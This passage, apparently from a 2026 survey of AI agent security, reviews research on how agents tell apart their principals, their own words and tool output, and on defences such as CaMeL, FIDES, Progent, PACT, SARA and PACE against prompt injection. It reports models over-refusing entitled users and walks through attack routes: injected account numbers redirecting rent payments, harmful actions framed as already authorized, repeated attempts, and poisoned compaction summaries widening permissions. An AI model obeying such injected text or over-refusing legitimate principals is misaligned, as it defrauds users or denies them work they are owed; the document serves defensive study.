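GPT-5.6 Sol protected the data largely by refusing people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from a near-perfect 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, a decline that a single-question test would not have shown.

Yang and colleagues then reran conversations with only one person speaking. GPT-5.2 leaked data in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker, but never when legitimate users were also present. Its utility score for authorized users was 99.5 when they were alone and 60.3 when others were present. The model seems to have set one level of caution for the whole conversation, when it should have set one for each person. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked more when others were present.

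The clearest evidence that models have trouble telling people apart came from a meeting-scheduling test, in which four models had to find a time that suited several participants. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when one organizer relayed the same constraints on everyone's behalf.

### Loyalty when the other party is not a principal

Some agents spend most of a task talking to someone they don't work for, such as an agent that sells Ana's car for her by negotiating with a buyer. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studied this situation with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 multi-turn cases. In one, the seller asks $15,000, would accept $12,000 and tells the agent to keep that minimum secret. The buyer then asks for the lowest price, claims to be in a hurry and threatens to leave. Other cases test whether the agent still does what its principal legitimately asks,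 since an agent could avoid every leak by refusing everything.

Thirteen models each went through 36 of the cases under three prompts. Nine failed at most 19.5% of the time. GLM-4.6 failed 46.0%, GPT-5-mini 53.6%, GPT-5 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B 75.3%. The three worst models leaked secrets in only 3% of conversations but refused or missed a legitimate request in 67%. Models also played the buyers and other counterparties, and skilled human negotiators would probably extract more from the agents.

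A small experiment by Li and Shi separated attribution from weight. When a prompt told the agent to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger, the agent wrongly refused its own principal in 9 of 12 test cases, for example when the principal wanted help with a self-review. Li and Shi then added a tag to each message identifying whom the agent was talking to, and wrong refusals fell to 3 of 12. Most of the original refusals were therefore mistakes about identity rather than unwillingness to help the principal. Twelve cases are few, but the tag also helped in new cases and when the other party tried to forge it.

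Neither prompts nor further training produced a model that both leaked little and refused little. Li and Shi call this a structural limit, but their evidence doesn't establish that, because they tried only a few methods on fairly small models. They cite a similar trade-off from Anthropic, which reported that removing some training against adversarial agents made Claude Opus 4.8 more honest but easier to scam. One of the two researchers works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers.

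### Telling its own words from the user's

An agent often repeats what it has read, so a number from a notice may reappear in its own plan. Some users have reported agents that wrote approvals themselves and then acted on them. To avoid such errors, a model has to keep track of which words it produced and which it received.

Psychologists call this ability reality monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a psychological test of it in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. In half of the trials, the model received a pair of words and copied the second. In the other half, it received one word and invented a partner for it. In both cases, it then had to say whether the second word was "external" or "internal". The model's own messages contained both kinds of word, so it had to check whether the word had appeared first in the user's message.

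When the researchers asked immediately, all six models identified all of their own words. Their accuracy on the user's words varied, falling to 48% for Gemma 3 12B in one version of the test. The perfect scores therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer "internal" (the model's own word).

In a harder version, the models went through 10 or 20 word pairs before any questions about their source. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. The average, 57%, is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The gap arose partly because the models now favoured the answer "external". One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

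A standard measure separates this leaning from real ability:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of its own words that the model labels as its own, F is the share of the user's words that it labels as its own, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that answers the same way regardless of the source has a d′ of 0. Most models scored near 0. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.0 on the shorter list and 1.6 on the longer one.

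Feedback on each answer didn't reliably help. It brought accuracy on both kinds of word to about 57%. However, Gemma 3 12B began to give reversed answers, and its d′ fell to −0.95 on the shorter list. Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate on that list, but its stated confidence became worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

These models are old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024 and the others in spring 2025. The Gemma models have 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Llama 4 uses only about 17 billion of its parameters at a time. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum text length at the software's default. If that was too short for the longer conversations, the models would have lost some early words altogether. The experiment shows that immediate questioning can overstate source memory, but not how today's large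 agents would score.

### When models share internal memory

In some multi-agent systems, one model reads another's key-value cache instead of text. The cache holds the numbers a model stores for each token so that attention can use them later. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, tested whether the receiving model can still distinguish its own memory from the other model's. Two copies of a model, Theta and Lambda, each read a card about choosing a delivery service. Theta's card made reliability the priority, and Lambda's made it speed. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let Theta read Lambda's cache.

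Theta gave the correct surcharge every time, so it had received the information. But when Xu asked which priority it had received at the start, Theta named Lambda's in 49% of answers, both with Qwen3 4B and with Llama 3.1 8B. It made this error even though Lambda's name was in the shared memory, and it never made it without the link. When Lambda instead sent a short text message signed with its name, Theta never claimed Lambda's priority as its own.

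In this first arrangement, Lambda's memory occupied the same token positions as Theta's. Placing it in front of Theta's memory reduced the error to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. Even in Qwen, Theta still didn't reliably identify who had which priority, and it got Lambda's right in only 13% of answers, down from 17%.

Xu also asked whether another participant's memory had been inserted into Theta's. Qwen answered yes in 96% of cases when Lambda's memory counted double, and in 1% when there was no link. But it also answered yes in 94% of cases when the inserted memory was a copy of Theta's own, so it could report that something had been inserted but not whose it was. Both models are very small and the task is artificial. The result applies to systems that share caches, and most agents don't share them.

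### What questioning a model can reveal

If Ana asks her assistant who supplied the account number, a correct answer is evidence that the model can find the source in its transcript, but not that the source affected its choice of payment. Answering the question requires a new computation, in which the model may look up the source for the first time. Even closely related questions can give different results. After the move in Xu's experiment, Llama gave its own priority as the one it was using in 94% of answers, but still gave Lambda's as the one it had received in 43%.

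The lack of a warning in a model's reply is also poor evidence that the model followed every instruction. Laddha and colleagues used a keyword search and found that at most 2.9% of replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, so models seldom give a warning when they ignore an instruction.

Researchers can also misread models' answers. The first version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) seemed to show that models recognized forged authority and acted on it anyway. The author has withdrawn that reading. The automatic check for recognition had mostly matched negated phrases, so a reply that denied seeing a forgery could count as spotting one. Two judges reviewed 150 new responses and found none that both agreed had treated the claim of authority as fabricated.

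A better test combines questions with changes to the transcript. A researcher could ask about the source in a copy of the conversation, so that the question can't affect the payment. Separately, the researcher could run the task once with the new account number in the notice and once with the same number in Ana's own request. The combination of results is more informative than either alone:

| | The model names the notice as the source | The model names Ana as the source |
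|---|---|---|
| It pays only when Ana gives the number | Attribution and weight both work in this case | The action depends on the author, although the model's answer is wrong |
| It pays whoever gives the number | The model can identify the source but gives it too much weight | Attribution has probably failed, and the weight remains untested |

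## Benchmarks of systems that label data outside the model

A harness can track where an account number came from without asking the model. It labels the number when the mail tool returns it, carries the label along and checks it before any money moves. The obstacle is Denning's join rule, under which everything a model writes after reading the landlord's notice carries the notice's label. Designers therefore either control which model reads the notice or restrict what the harness lets any model do afterwards.

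### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code one line at a time. A planner model sees Ana's request and the list of tools, but no tool output. For the rent, it might write this program:

```
notice = search_mail("rent")
account = extract(notice, "account number for the rent")
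send_money(account, 900)
```

The payment then goes through four steps:

1. The interpreter runs the search and stores the notice with a label that records its source and who may read it. The planner never sees the text.
2. A second model reads the notice and returns the account number. This model has no tools, so an order hidden in the notice can't make it send anything, though it may still return a thief's number.
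3. The interpreter gives `account` the label of the notice. The figure 900 keeps Ana's label, because the planner had read only her request when it wrote the program.
4. Before running `send_money`, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. If the policy says that recipients must come from Ana, the interpreter stops and asks her.

The notice can't change the amount, add a second payment or call another tool, because the planner fixed all of that before anyone opened the mail. For the amount, this achieves noninterference by design. But the recipient depends on the notice, so only the policy in the last step protects it, and with a looser policy CaMeL would pay the thief.

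The planner also has to foresee what the task will need. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and add a meeting to a calendar if the email proposes one. Untrusted text has to determine the action, so CaMeL falls back on asking the user. The paper also reports that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways to leak information past it. In one, the program's actions depend indirectly on a secret, and in the other, an attacker triggers an error that reveals information. Both are implicit flows, which labels on arguments miss.

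### FIDES

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps a single planner that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. To make this safe, the harness hides any tool output that would lower the transcript's trust level if added. It stores that output and shows the planner only a name for it, such as `#search_mail_0`, while leaving trusted output visible.

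The planner can pass the stored text's name to another tool without seeing the text, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the text, but the transcript then takes on the text's label, and the harness blocks consequential calls from then on.

FIDES also labels an answer by how much information it can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice from a fixed list carries a little more, and free text has no limit. A policy can accept a one-bit answer drawn from untrusted text, because an attacker can do little with it. An account number that Ana has never used would have to arrive as free text, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the payment. One bit can still do harm if, for example, the planner checks whether someone has already paid this month's rent, because a false "yes" is enough to cancel the payment.

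To protect secrets, Costa and colleagues guarantee explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It covers data that moves directly into an output, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. In their view, full noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent has read something confidential.

FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo when its policies were on. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, because the basic planner's transcript became untrusted sooner. With the policies off, attacks got through every planner tested, including FIDES. The policies therefore block the attacks, while hiding text helps the agent keep working under them.

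### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the model read everything but restricts its tool calls. A model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls, with conditions on their arguments, and ordinary code blocks any call the list doesn't cover. Ana's list might permit any mail search and any payment of exactly 900 euros.

As results come in, the model proposes changes to the list of permitted calls. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, compares the old list with the new one. If the new list permits a call that the old one didn't, the change needs approval. If the change only removes calls, the harness applies it immediately. Shi and colleagues proved that this prevents the set of permitted calls from growing without approval.

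This guarantee doesn't help Ana if her first list is too broad. Suppose she didn't name a recipient, so the list permits a 900-euro payment to anyone. After reading the notice, the model proposes to permit payments to the new account only. The old list already permitted that payment, so the solver classifies the change as a narrowing and nobody has to approve it. The list now allows a payment to the thief and forbids one to the landlord's old account. If the first list had left out payments, the same proposal would have been an expansion, and Ana could have rejected it. Progent checks the value of each argument, but as Narisetty and colleagues point out, it doesn't track where that value came from.

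Progent nevertheless stopped most attacks in tests with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without it and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. These tests approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first list and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes there were expansions, so a user would have few to review.

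### Why one label for a whole call fails

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to email her flatmate a summary of the landlord's notice. The text of the email has to come from the notice, while the address has to come from Ana. An attacker would want both to come from the notice:

| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's email | Ana | The notice |
| The attack | The notice | The notice |

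A monitor that gives each call a single label has to use the label of the call's least trusted argument. Both calls have an untrusted body, so they get the same label, and the monitor must block both or allow both. Blocking them stops Ana from sending her summary, while allowing them lets the attacker choose the recipient.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this example into a proof and proposes PACT, a monitor that checks each argument separately. PACT assigns each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content. A target, such as an address or bank account, must come from the user or a more trusted source, while content may come from anywhere. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps the origins of both, as under Denning's rule, and takes the lower of the two trust levels.

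PACT would block the attack and let the summary go to Ana's flatmate. It would also block the rent payment to the new account, because `recipient` is a target and its value comes from an email.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to monitors that use one label per call. Fan and colleagues put CaMeL and FIDES in that class. FIDES, at least, doesn't fit well, because Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. The comparison on 17 constructed scenarios has the same weakness, because it used simplified versions of both systems written by Fan and colleagues. PACT allowed all nine legitimate calls and blocked all eight attacks. The simplified CaMeL also blocked every attack but allowed only three of the legitimate calls, and the simplified FIDES made errors on both legitimate calls and attacks.

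Those scenarios came with correct labels. In practice, a system has to work out what each argument does (its role) and where its value came from (its origin). On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic labelling got the role right 87.1% of the time and the origin right 77.4% of the time. Systematic mistakes are the most dangerous kind. When the researchers labelled every target as content, PACT's security score fell from 100% to 40%. In a controlled test, security fell to 80% when origins weren't carried over from earlier steps, because an attacker's text could pass through an intermediate tool and lose its connection with the web page it came from.

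Fan and colleagues also ran PACT with automatic labels on version 1 of AgentDojo. On the three strongest of five models, it blocked every attack and completed 38% to 46% of the tasks, compared with 29% to 31% for CaMeL. This is a clear gain in useful work but weak evidence of security, because few of the 27 injection tasks succeeded against these models even without a defence. The scores imply that only one succeeded against each of two models and three against the third.

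### Separating influence from permission

Even a correct origin label doesn't show whether a value serves the user's request, because many legitimate values come from tool output. If Ana asks her assistant to find her tenancy agreement and send it to her flatmate, the assistant learns the file's identifier from a search result. The same result might contain a request to send a copy to someone else. The file identifier and the extra recipient would then have the same origin label, though Ana's request requires only the identifier.

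*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system called SARA that keeps three records to tell these cases apart:

- A contract, derived from the user's request, lists the effects she allows, their scope and any values she gave.
- A second record lists actions that tool output has urged. A separate model reads each output without seeing the request and notes the tool, argument and value involved. An email address in a signature is ordinary data, but the same address in "forward the report here" goes on the record.
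- A history of calls that the harness allowed and that succeeded can supply values such as file identifiers.

In a full review, a call must fit the contract, follow from the history and have support for every argument. If tool output contains text urging the use of a value, a later appearance of that value doesn't count as support on its own. Without that rule, an attacker could get an address into the transcript, wait for an ordinary tool call to repeat it, and have the harness accept the repetition as evidence.

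On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded against the full SARA system 0.06% of the time. The rate was 3.37% without the record of urged actions and 2.49% without the ability to reject calls based on their arguments. Removing the history didn't raise the rate, but it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63% to 53%.

SARA may not fully review Ana's notice, because it starts full reviews only after some tool output has urged an action. The separate model may treat "Rent is now payable to the following account" as ordinary data, since it is a statement of fact. In that case, if nothing else in the transcript urges an action, the payment goes through on the default path. Attacks that work purely through data are outside the paper's scope.

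*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about influence from a different starting point. It runs two checks just before each tool call. The path check graphs where the data came from and looks for a route from untrusted text or a secret to a harmful effect. The authority check compares the call's effects with permissions that ordinary code derives from the authenticated request, and nothing the model writes can add to those permissions.

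On a sample of AgentDojo cases, each check used alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero. The path check also reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the authority check reduced it to 64.6%. Untrusted text influences so much legitimate work that influence alone is a bad reason to refuse a call. The version of PACE that the researchers tested on all their benchmarks therefore lets the authority check restore a call that the path check has blocked. Their proof that no path remains from the untrusted source to the harmful effect doesn't cover restored calls, as they acknowledge.

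Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. In the smaller sample, however, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend heavily on what tools return.

Li and colleagues also show why inspecting an add-on before installation can't always replace these checks. A mail add-on might always run the same code, `send_email(body)`, and rely on written instructions for what the model puts in the body. The instructions in a safe version specify a fixed template, while those in a malicious version specify a password from the transcript. A reviewer who examines only the code can't distinguish the two, so the harness still has to check what the add-on tries to send.

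### NeuroTaint: reconstructing influence afterwards

The systems described so far decide whether a call may proceed. An investigator who finds that Ana's money has gone to a thief instead wants to know which text caused the payment. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which is designed to find this out from the agent's logs.

NeuroTaint first connects each consequential call to the untrusted sources that could have reached it, including text that the agent stored in memory days earlier. It then compares those sources with the call's arguments, looking for copied strings, shared fragments and similar meaning. This comparison would find an account number copied from the notice.

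If nothing matches, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a neutral passage such as "No relevant information found" and uses a judge model to assess whether the agent would still have made the same call. For example, if the notice threatened eviction and the assistant then paid the old account, neither argument of the call would contain anything from the notice. NeuroTaint would still identify the notice as the cause if the judge model found that the assistant would not have made the payment without it.

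This is the test of influence from the rent example, except that the judge, which is also a model, predicts the other model's behaviour instead of running the task again.

The test also removes sources one at a time. If two emails each threatened eviction and either would have been enough to make the assistant pay, removing one wouldn't change the outcome, so both would pass the test. An attacker could exploit this by sending the threat twice. Because the analysis starts from a consequential call, it also misses cases where a false message persuades the assistant not to pay.

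Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built from 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text was meant to influence the action in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES.

The gap partly reflects the choice of task. FIDES is designed to stop unsafe calls, and the version tested treated any route from a source to a consequential tool as evidence of influence. It also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because of an integration problem. Excluding those four raises its F1 score only to about 0.58, so NeuroTaint still leads on this benchmark. The systems performed almost identically on two benchmarks that other researchers built to measure unsafe actions.

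NeuroTaint's score also depends on the agent, falling to 0.68 when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1-mini. TaintBench labels a scenario by what should happen in it, but stronger models often ignored the planted text, so there was sometimes no influence to find. The lower score therefore doesn't show that NeuroTaint is less accurate on their logs.

### Task completion, attack success and cost

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* provides the clearest comparison, testing ten defences with the same models and attacks. Its version of AgentDojo has 92 user tasks and 3,528 attacks, and its version of AgentDyn has 141 tasks and 5,202 attacks. The table gives its results for GPT-4o-mini and three results from other studies. Each pair of figures shows the agent's results without the defence, then with it.

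| Defence | Benchmark and model | Tasks completed | Attack success | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, 92 tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% → 40.9% | 15.8% → 0.11% | 2.1 times the input tokens |
| SARA | AgentDojo, 92 tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% → 66.7% | 15.8% → 0.06% | 1.9 times the input tokens |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, 141 tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% → 25.3% | 16.1% → 0.12% | 1.7 times the input tokens |
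| SARA | AgentDyn, 141 tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% → 56.0% | 16.1% → 0.17% | 2.2 times the input tokens |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3, under attack | 84% → 77% | None succeeded | 2.8 times the input tokens |
| PACT | AgentDojo v1, 97 tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% → 46.4% | 11.1% → 0% | Under 0.3 milliseconds per check, plus model calls for labelling |
| Progent | AgentDojo, part of three suites, Qwen2.5 7B, under attack | 45.2% → 27.1% | 25.8% → 4.2% | About 15 times the model calls |

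CaMeL's designers reported the result with o3, and Narisetty and colleagues reported the one for Progent. Comparisons between rows from different studies are unreliable because the tasks, attacks and models all differ. In the first four rows, CaMeL and SARA both block nearly every attack, but CaMeL also prevents far more useful work. The loss is greatest on AgentDyn, where a planner that can't see tool output has trouble choosing the next step. The loss also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, CaMeL completed 71.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 87.7% for the undefended agent.

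A defence can also help an agent finish more tasks while under attack. The undefended Gemini agent completed 57.4% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, and CaMeL raised this to 77.9%, presumably because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often stops following the user's.

Two of these research groups report very different results for CaMeL. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* measured attack success of at most 0.28% in all four of its settings. Li and colleagues measured 0.3% on AgentDojo with a Qwen model, but 28% with DeepSeek and 36% with a GPT-5.6 model. The results differ partly because Li and colleagues reported the most successful type of attack for each model, while the other study reported an average. But injected text in a tool's output shouldn't reach CaMeL's planner at all, so a rate of 36% suggests that the groups used different policies or counted different outcomes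 as successful attacks. CaMeL also completed 25% to 49% of AgentDyn tasks in one study but at most 4% in the other. These differences are a reason to be wary of any single figure for CaMeL, especially one from a group that is presenting a competing system.

### Attackers who know the defence

All of these benchmarks contain attacks that someone wrote without knowing which defence they would face. A real attacker can study the defence first and try again after each failure.

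*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences that operate inside the model or on the text it reads. Some scanned the text for attacks, and others trained the model to ignore them. "Spotlighting" marked untrusted passages, and "sandwiching" repeated the user's request after each tool result. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, the original papers reported attack success near zero for most of the 12. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers reached 100%.

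An attacker can also overcome a model's own resistance just by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Code that compares an account number with a fixed list gives the same answer on the hundredth attempt as on the first. The model that writes Progent's list isn't guaranteed to be that consistent, so it is the natural target for an attacker.

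Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model with injected text that described the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorized, to try to get the model to add it to the list. Progent had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. Shi and colleagues had earlier found success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2% in similar attacks on their own system.

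This is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a capable attacker. The researchers used one attack template and a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the list. The harmless wording may have made the agent less likely to act, so the low figure could reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so only the banking and chat tasks can show whether it helps. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

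PACE was tested against a more persistent attacker, which searched for effective wordings in up to 50 attempts per target. The attacker succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without the defence and on none with it. With 30 targets, the attacker's true success rate against the defence could be as high as 11%.

Every target in the PACE search was an action outside what the user had authorized, which is what the authority check is designed to detect. Narisetty and colleagues say their next experiment is the harder case, in which an attack reaches its goal using only calls the user has allowed. For example, an attack could use a permitted payment call to send 900 euros to the wrong landlord.

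### Harms that labels do not stop

If Ana lets her landlord's latest email determine the recipient, the policy has to accept an account number from an email. If a thief wrote that email, the harness labels the number correctly, finds that the policy allows it and sends the money. Fei and colleagues' bound applies here, so the harness must either get evidence about the sender or ask Ana.

If the harness stops to ask her about every payment that depends on an email, she may start approving them without reading the details. An attacker can also write the notice so that the change looks routine.

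Fields that carry content are designed to accept text from outside sources. In the email to Ana's flatmate, PACT would correctly allow the body to come from the notice. If the notice contains a thief's account number, the summary will include it, and the flatmate may pay his share of the rent to the thief even though Ana's system made no unauthorized call. Harms that consist only of misleading text are also outside the scope of Progent and CaMeL.

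PACT doesn't cover attacks on the choice of tool either. A stranger's message could persuade the assistant to cancel Ana's standing order for the rent, using an order number that Ana supplied. Every argument in the tool call would then have a trusted origin, even though the stranger suggested the cancellation.

Finally, the rules that assign labels can mislabel data. These systems normally treat whatever the user types as trusted. If Ana pastes the landlord's notice into the chat, PACT's automatic labelling marks the new account number as hers because it exactly matches text she supplied. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES also treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

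## Experiments on summaries and stored memory

A label showing where data came from is useful only while it stays with the data. In long tasks, a model condenses the transcript to save space, and many agents also keep notes between sessions. Either step can preserve a stranger's account number but lose the record that it came from a stranger. Several studies from 2026 measured how this loss changes what an agent may do.

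### How compaction erases attribution

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a transcript nears the limit, compaction takes four steps:

1. The harness sends the earlier turns to the compactor with a prompt that asks for a detailed summary.
2. The compactor writes a single text based on all of those turns. In the rent task, they would include Ana's request, the sub-agent's report and the landlord's notice.
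3. The harness removes most or all of the earlier turns, along with their role tags, and inserts the summary as one message.
4. The agent carries on from the summary.

The inserted summary needs its own role tag, and harnesses usually tag it as a user message. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex, and the summary became the latest user message every time. Eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and OpenHands, are coded to do the same.

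Some security software treats the latest user message as the user's request. Fei and colleagues call this position the request slot. In the ordinary Claude Code sessions they examined, the user had written the latest user message at 96.2% of request starts, but after every compaction, that message was the summary. A developer who tested the rule on short sessions would miss this problem.

They studied the consequences with Progent, which turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls. In their example, a user asks about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because the list it made from the user's question doesn't include payments. The summary then records the blocked transfer as unfinished work. When Progent derives a new list from the summary, the only transfer it permits is the one to the attacker.

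Progent normally derives its list once per session, so the summary could not affect it. Fei and colleagues had it derive a new list for each request, because an agent with a frozen list completed the second task in 7 of 60 two-task sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with a fresh list. The failure therefore applies to harnesses that update permissions as the user makes new requests, as an assistant for everyday errands would have to.

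### The same summary in two positions

The researchers varied the summary's position and its content in turn to find out which caused the change. They used 15 banking tasks from AgentDojo, each with an injected order, and ran most conditions twice. After compaction, the user wrote only "Please continue from where we left off". The researchers then compared Progent's new list with the one from before compaction.

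| Input after compaction | List became wider | List named the attacker's account | List admitted the attacker's transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| User's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Summary in the request slot, injected text removed | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 | Not scored |
| Full summary in the request slot | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
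| Full summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Progent derives its list from the request slot and the tool descriptions alone, so it didn't use the summary that arrived as a tool result. The zeros in the last row confirm that the text reaches the list through the request slot, but they don't show that Progent identified the summary as untrusted.

The third row shows that a summary in the request slot often widened the list even without the injected text, perhaps because the summary described more activity than the follow-up did. But the attacker's account appeared on the list only when the injected text was present.

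Agents acted on these lists. In a larger set of 100 cases, the injected orders succeeded after compaction in 31 with Progent running and in 33 with no defence. In a repeat of the Progent runs, they succeeded in 26. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote these summaries, and newer compactors treat injected orders quite differently.

### What a summary keeps and how it marks it

Fei and colleagues split the failure into two factors. Let s be the share of summaries that keep the attacker's account number, and c the share of those for which the new list names it. Then:

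share of lists that name the account = s × c

With Claude Code's default compaction prompt, for instance, GPT-4o mini kept the account in 26 of 40 banking summaries, and 11 of the 26 resulting lists named it. So s is 0.65, c is 0.42, and their product is about 0.28.

If the summary drops the account, whatever writes the list can only guess it. A list of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different strings of consecutive characters. If the account is one of 2^h equally likely values, the chance that one of those strings matches it is at most ℓ² / 2^h. For a list of 2,000 characters and a random 16-digit account, the chance is less than one in a billion. In the experiments, 918 of 1,472 summaries dropped the attacker's identifier, and none of the lists derived from them included it.

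Dropping the account doesn't make the list safe, because the list can permit a payment without specifying the recipient, which allows a transfer to anyone. This happened in 78 of 410 banking summaries that had dropped the account. When the researchers let the agent act under such lists, it completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 runs, each time after rereading the poisoned item.

The second factor, c, depends on how the summary presents the account. The account appeared on the list in 7 of 230 cases when the summary used a warning word such as "suspicious" or "untrusted", and in 349 of 536 cases when it didn't. Summaries with warnings may differ in other ways too, so the researchers inserted one warning sentence into 150 summaries and changed nothing else. The account then appeared on 58 lists, down from 92. The warning itself therefore has an effect, but a smaller one than the raw comparison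 suggests.

Product designers influence both factors through the compaction prompt, though they probably don't think of it as a security setting. Claude Code ships eight such prompts. With GPT-4o mini, the share of banking summaries that kept the attacker's account ranged from 10% to 85% depending on the prompt. Summaries from Gemini CLI's prompt tended to record the payment as a transfer that Progent had blocked, and 3 of the 20 that kept the account led to a list naming it. Summaries from OpenHands's prompt listed the payment as pending work, and 9 of the 11 that kept the account led to a list naming it.

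Two newer compactors, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, flagged the injected order in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's identifier. But they rarely flagged an account that the attacker presented as plain data. In one test, a notice stated an account number without giving an order, and the user asked the agent to act on the notice. The two models flagged the account in only 3 of 32 summaries, and 18 of the 32 lists named it.

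The text-only bound explains the difference, because a false account number in a notice can look just like a true one. A live test of Claude Code showed the same pattern. Its summaries kept the account number from an injected order in 19 of 20 sessions but recorded that the agent had declined the order, and the lists left the number out. When a landlord's notice contained only the field "Rent account:" and the attacker's number, 4 of 5 lists allowed the rent to be redirected.

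### When the user has already named the account

One of Fei and colleagues' experiments resembles Ana's case, except that the user starts by giving the landlord's correct account number. The user then asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account as plain data. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. The table shows how often the list allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

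| Text that the list came from | GPT-4o wrote the list | GPT-5.5 wrote the list |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| User's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The user had settled the question before compaction, but the summary recorded the two accounts side by side. A stronger model wrote safer lists from the same summaries and still got most of them wrong. The final request, "pay this month's rent", didn't specify a recipient, so reading it alone left the recipient open every time. With lists derived from the summary, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini sent the money to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

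Results for other defences varied with what each treated as the source of authority. AlignmentCheck, an auditing tool that checks actions against the transcript's opening user message, allowed the attacker's transfer in 42 of 180 cases when the summary had kept the account and in 8 of 162 when it hadn't. CaMeL, which attaches authority to individual values, let through 3 of 36 attacks.

On 15 October 2026, OpenAI changed Guardian, Codex's own reviewer, so that it attributes summaries to the assistant. When the researchers falsified a summary to include a pending payment "from the user", the earlier version approved 5 of 33 malicious calls and the later version approved none. The numbers are small, but the change addresses the cause of the problem.

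### The witnessed-request gate

In Fei and colleagues' remedy, the agent reads the summary, which it needs to continue the work. The authorizer, which is the software that writes the permission list, reads only what the user wrote.

When Ana sends a message, the harness computes a message authentication code, a short string that depends on the message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code for a new message. The researchers call this code a witness. It covers the exact text, the session, the channel the text arrived on and a serial number. At compaction, a trusted program copies every witnessed message unchanged and computes a further code over the whole ordered list. Before anything derives permissions from the list, a gate makes three checks:

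| Check | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each message has a valid witness | Forged messages | A line in Ana's name that says to pay the new account |
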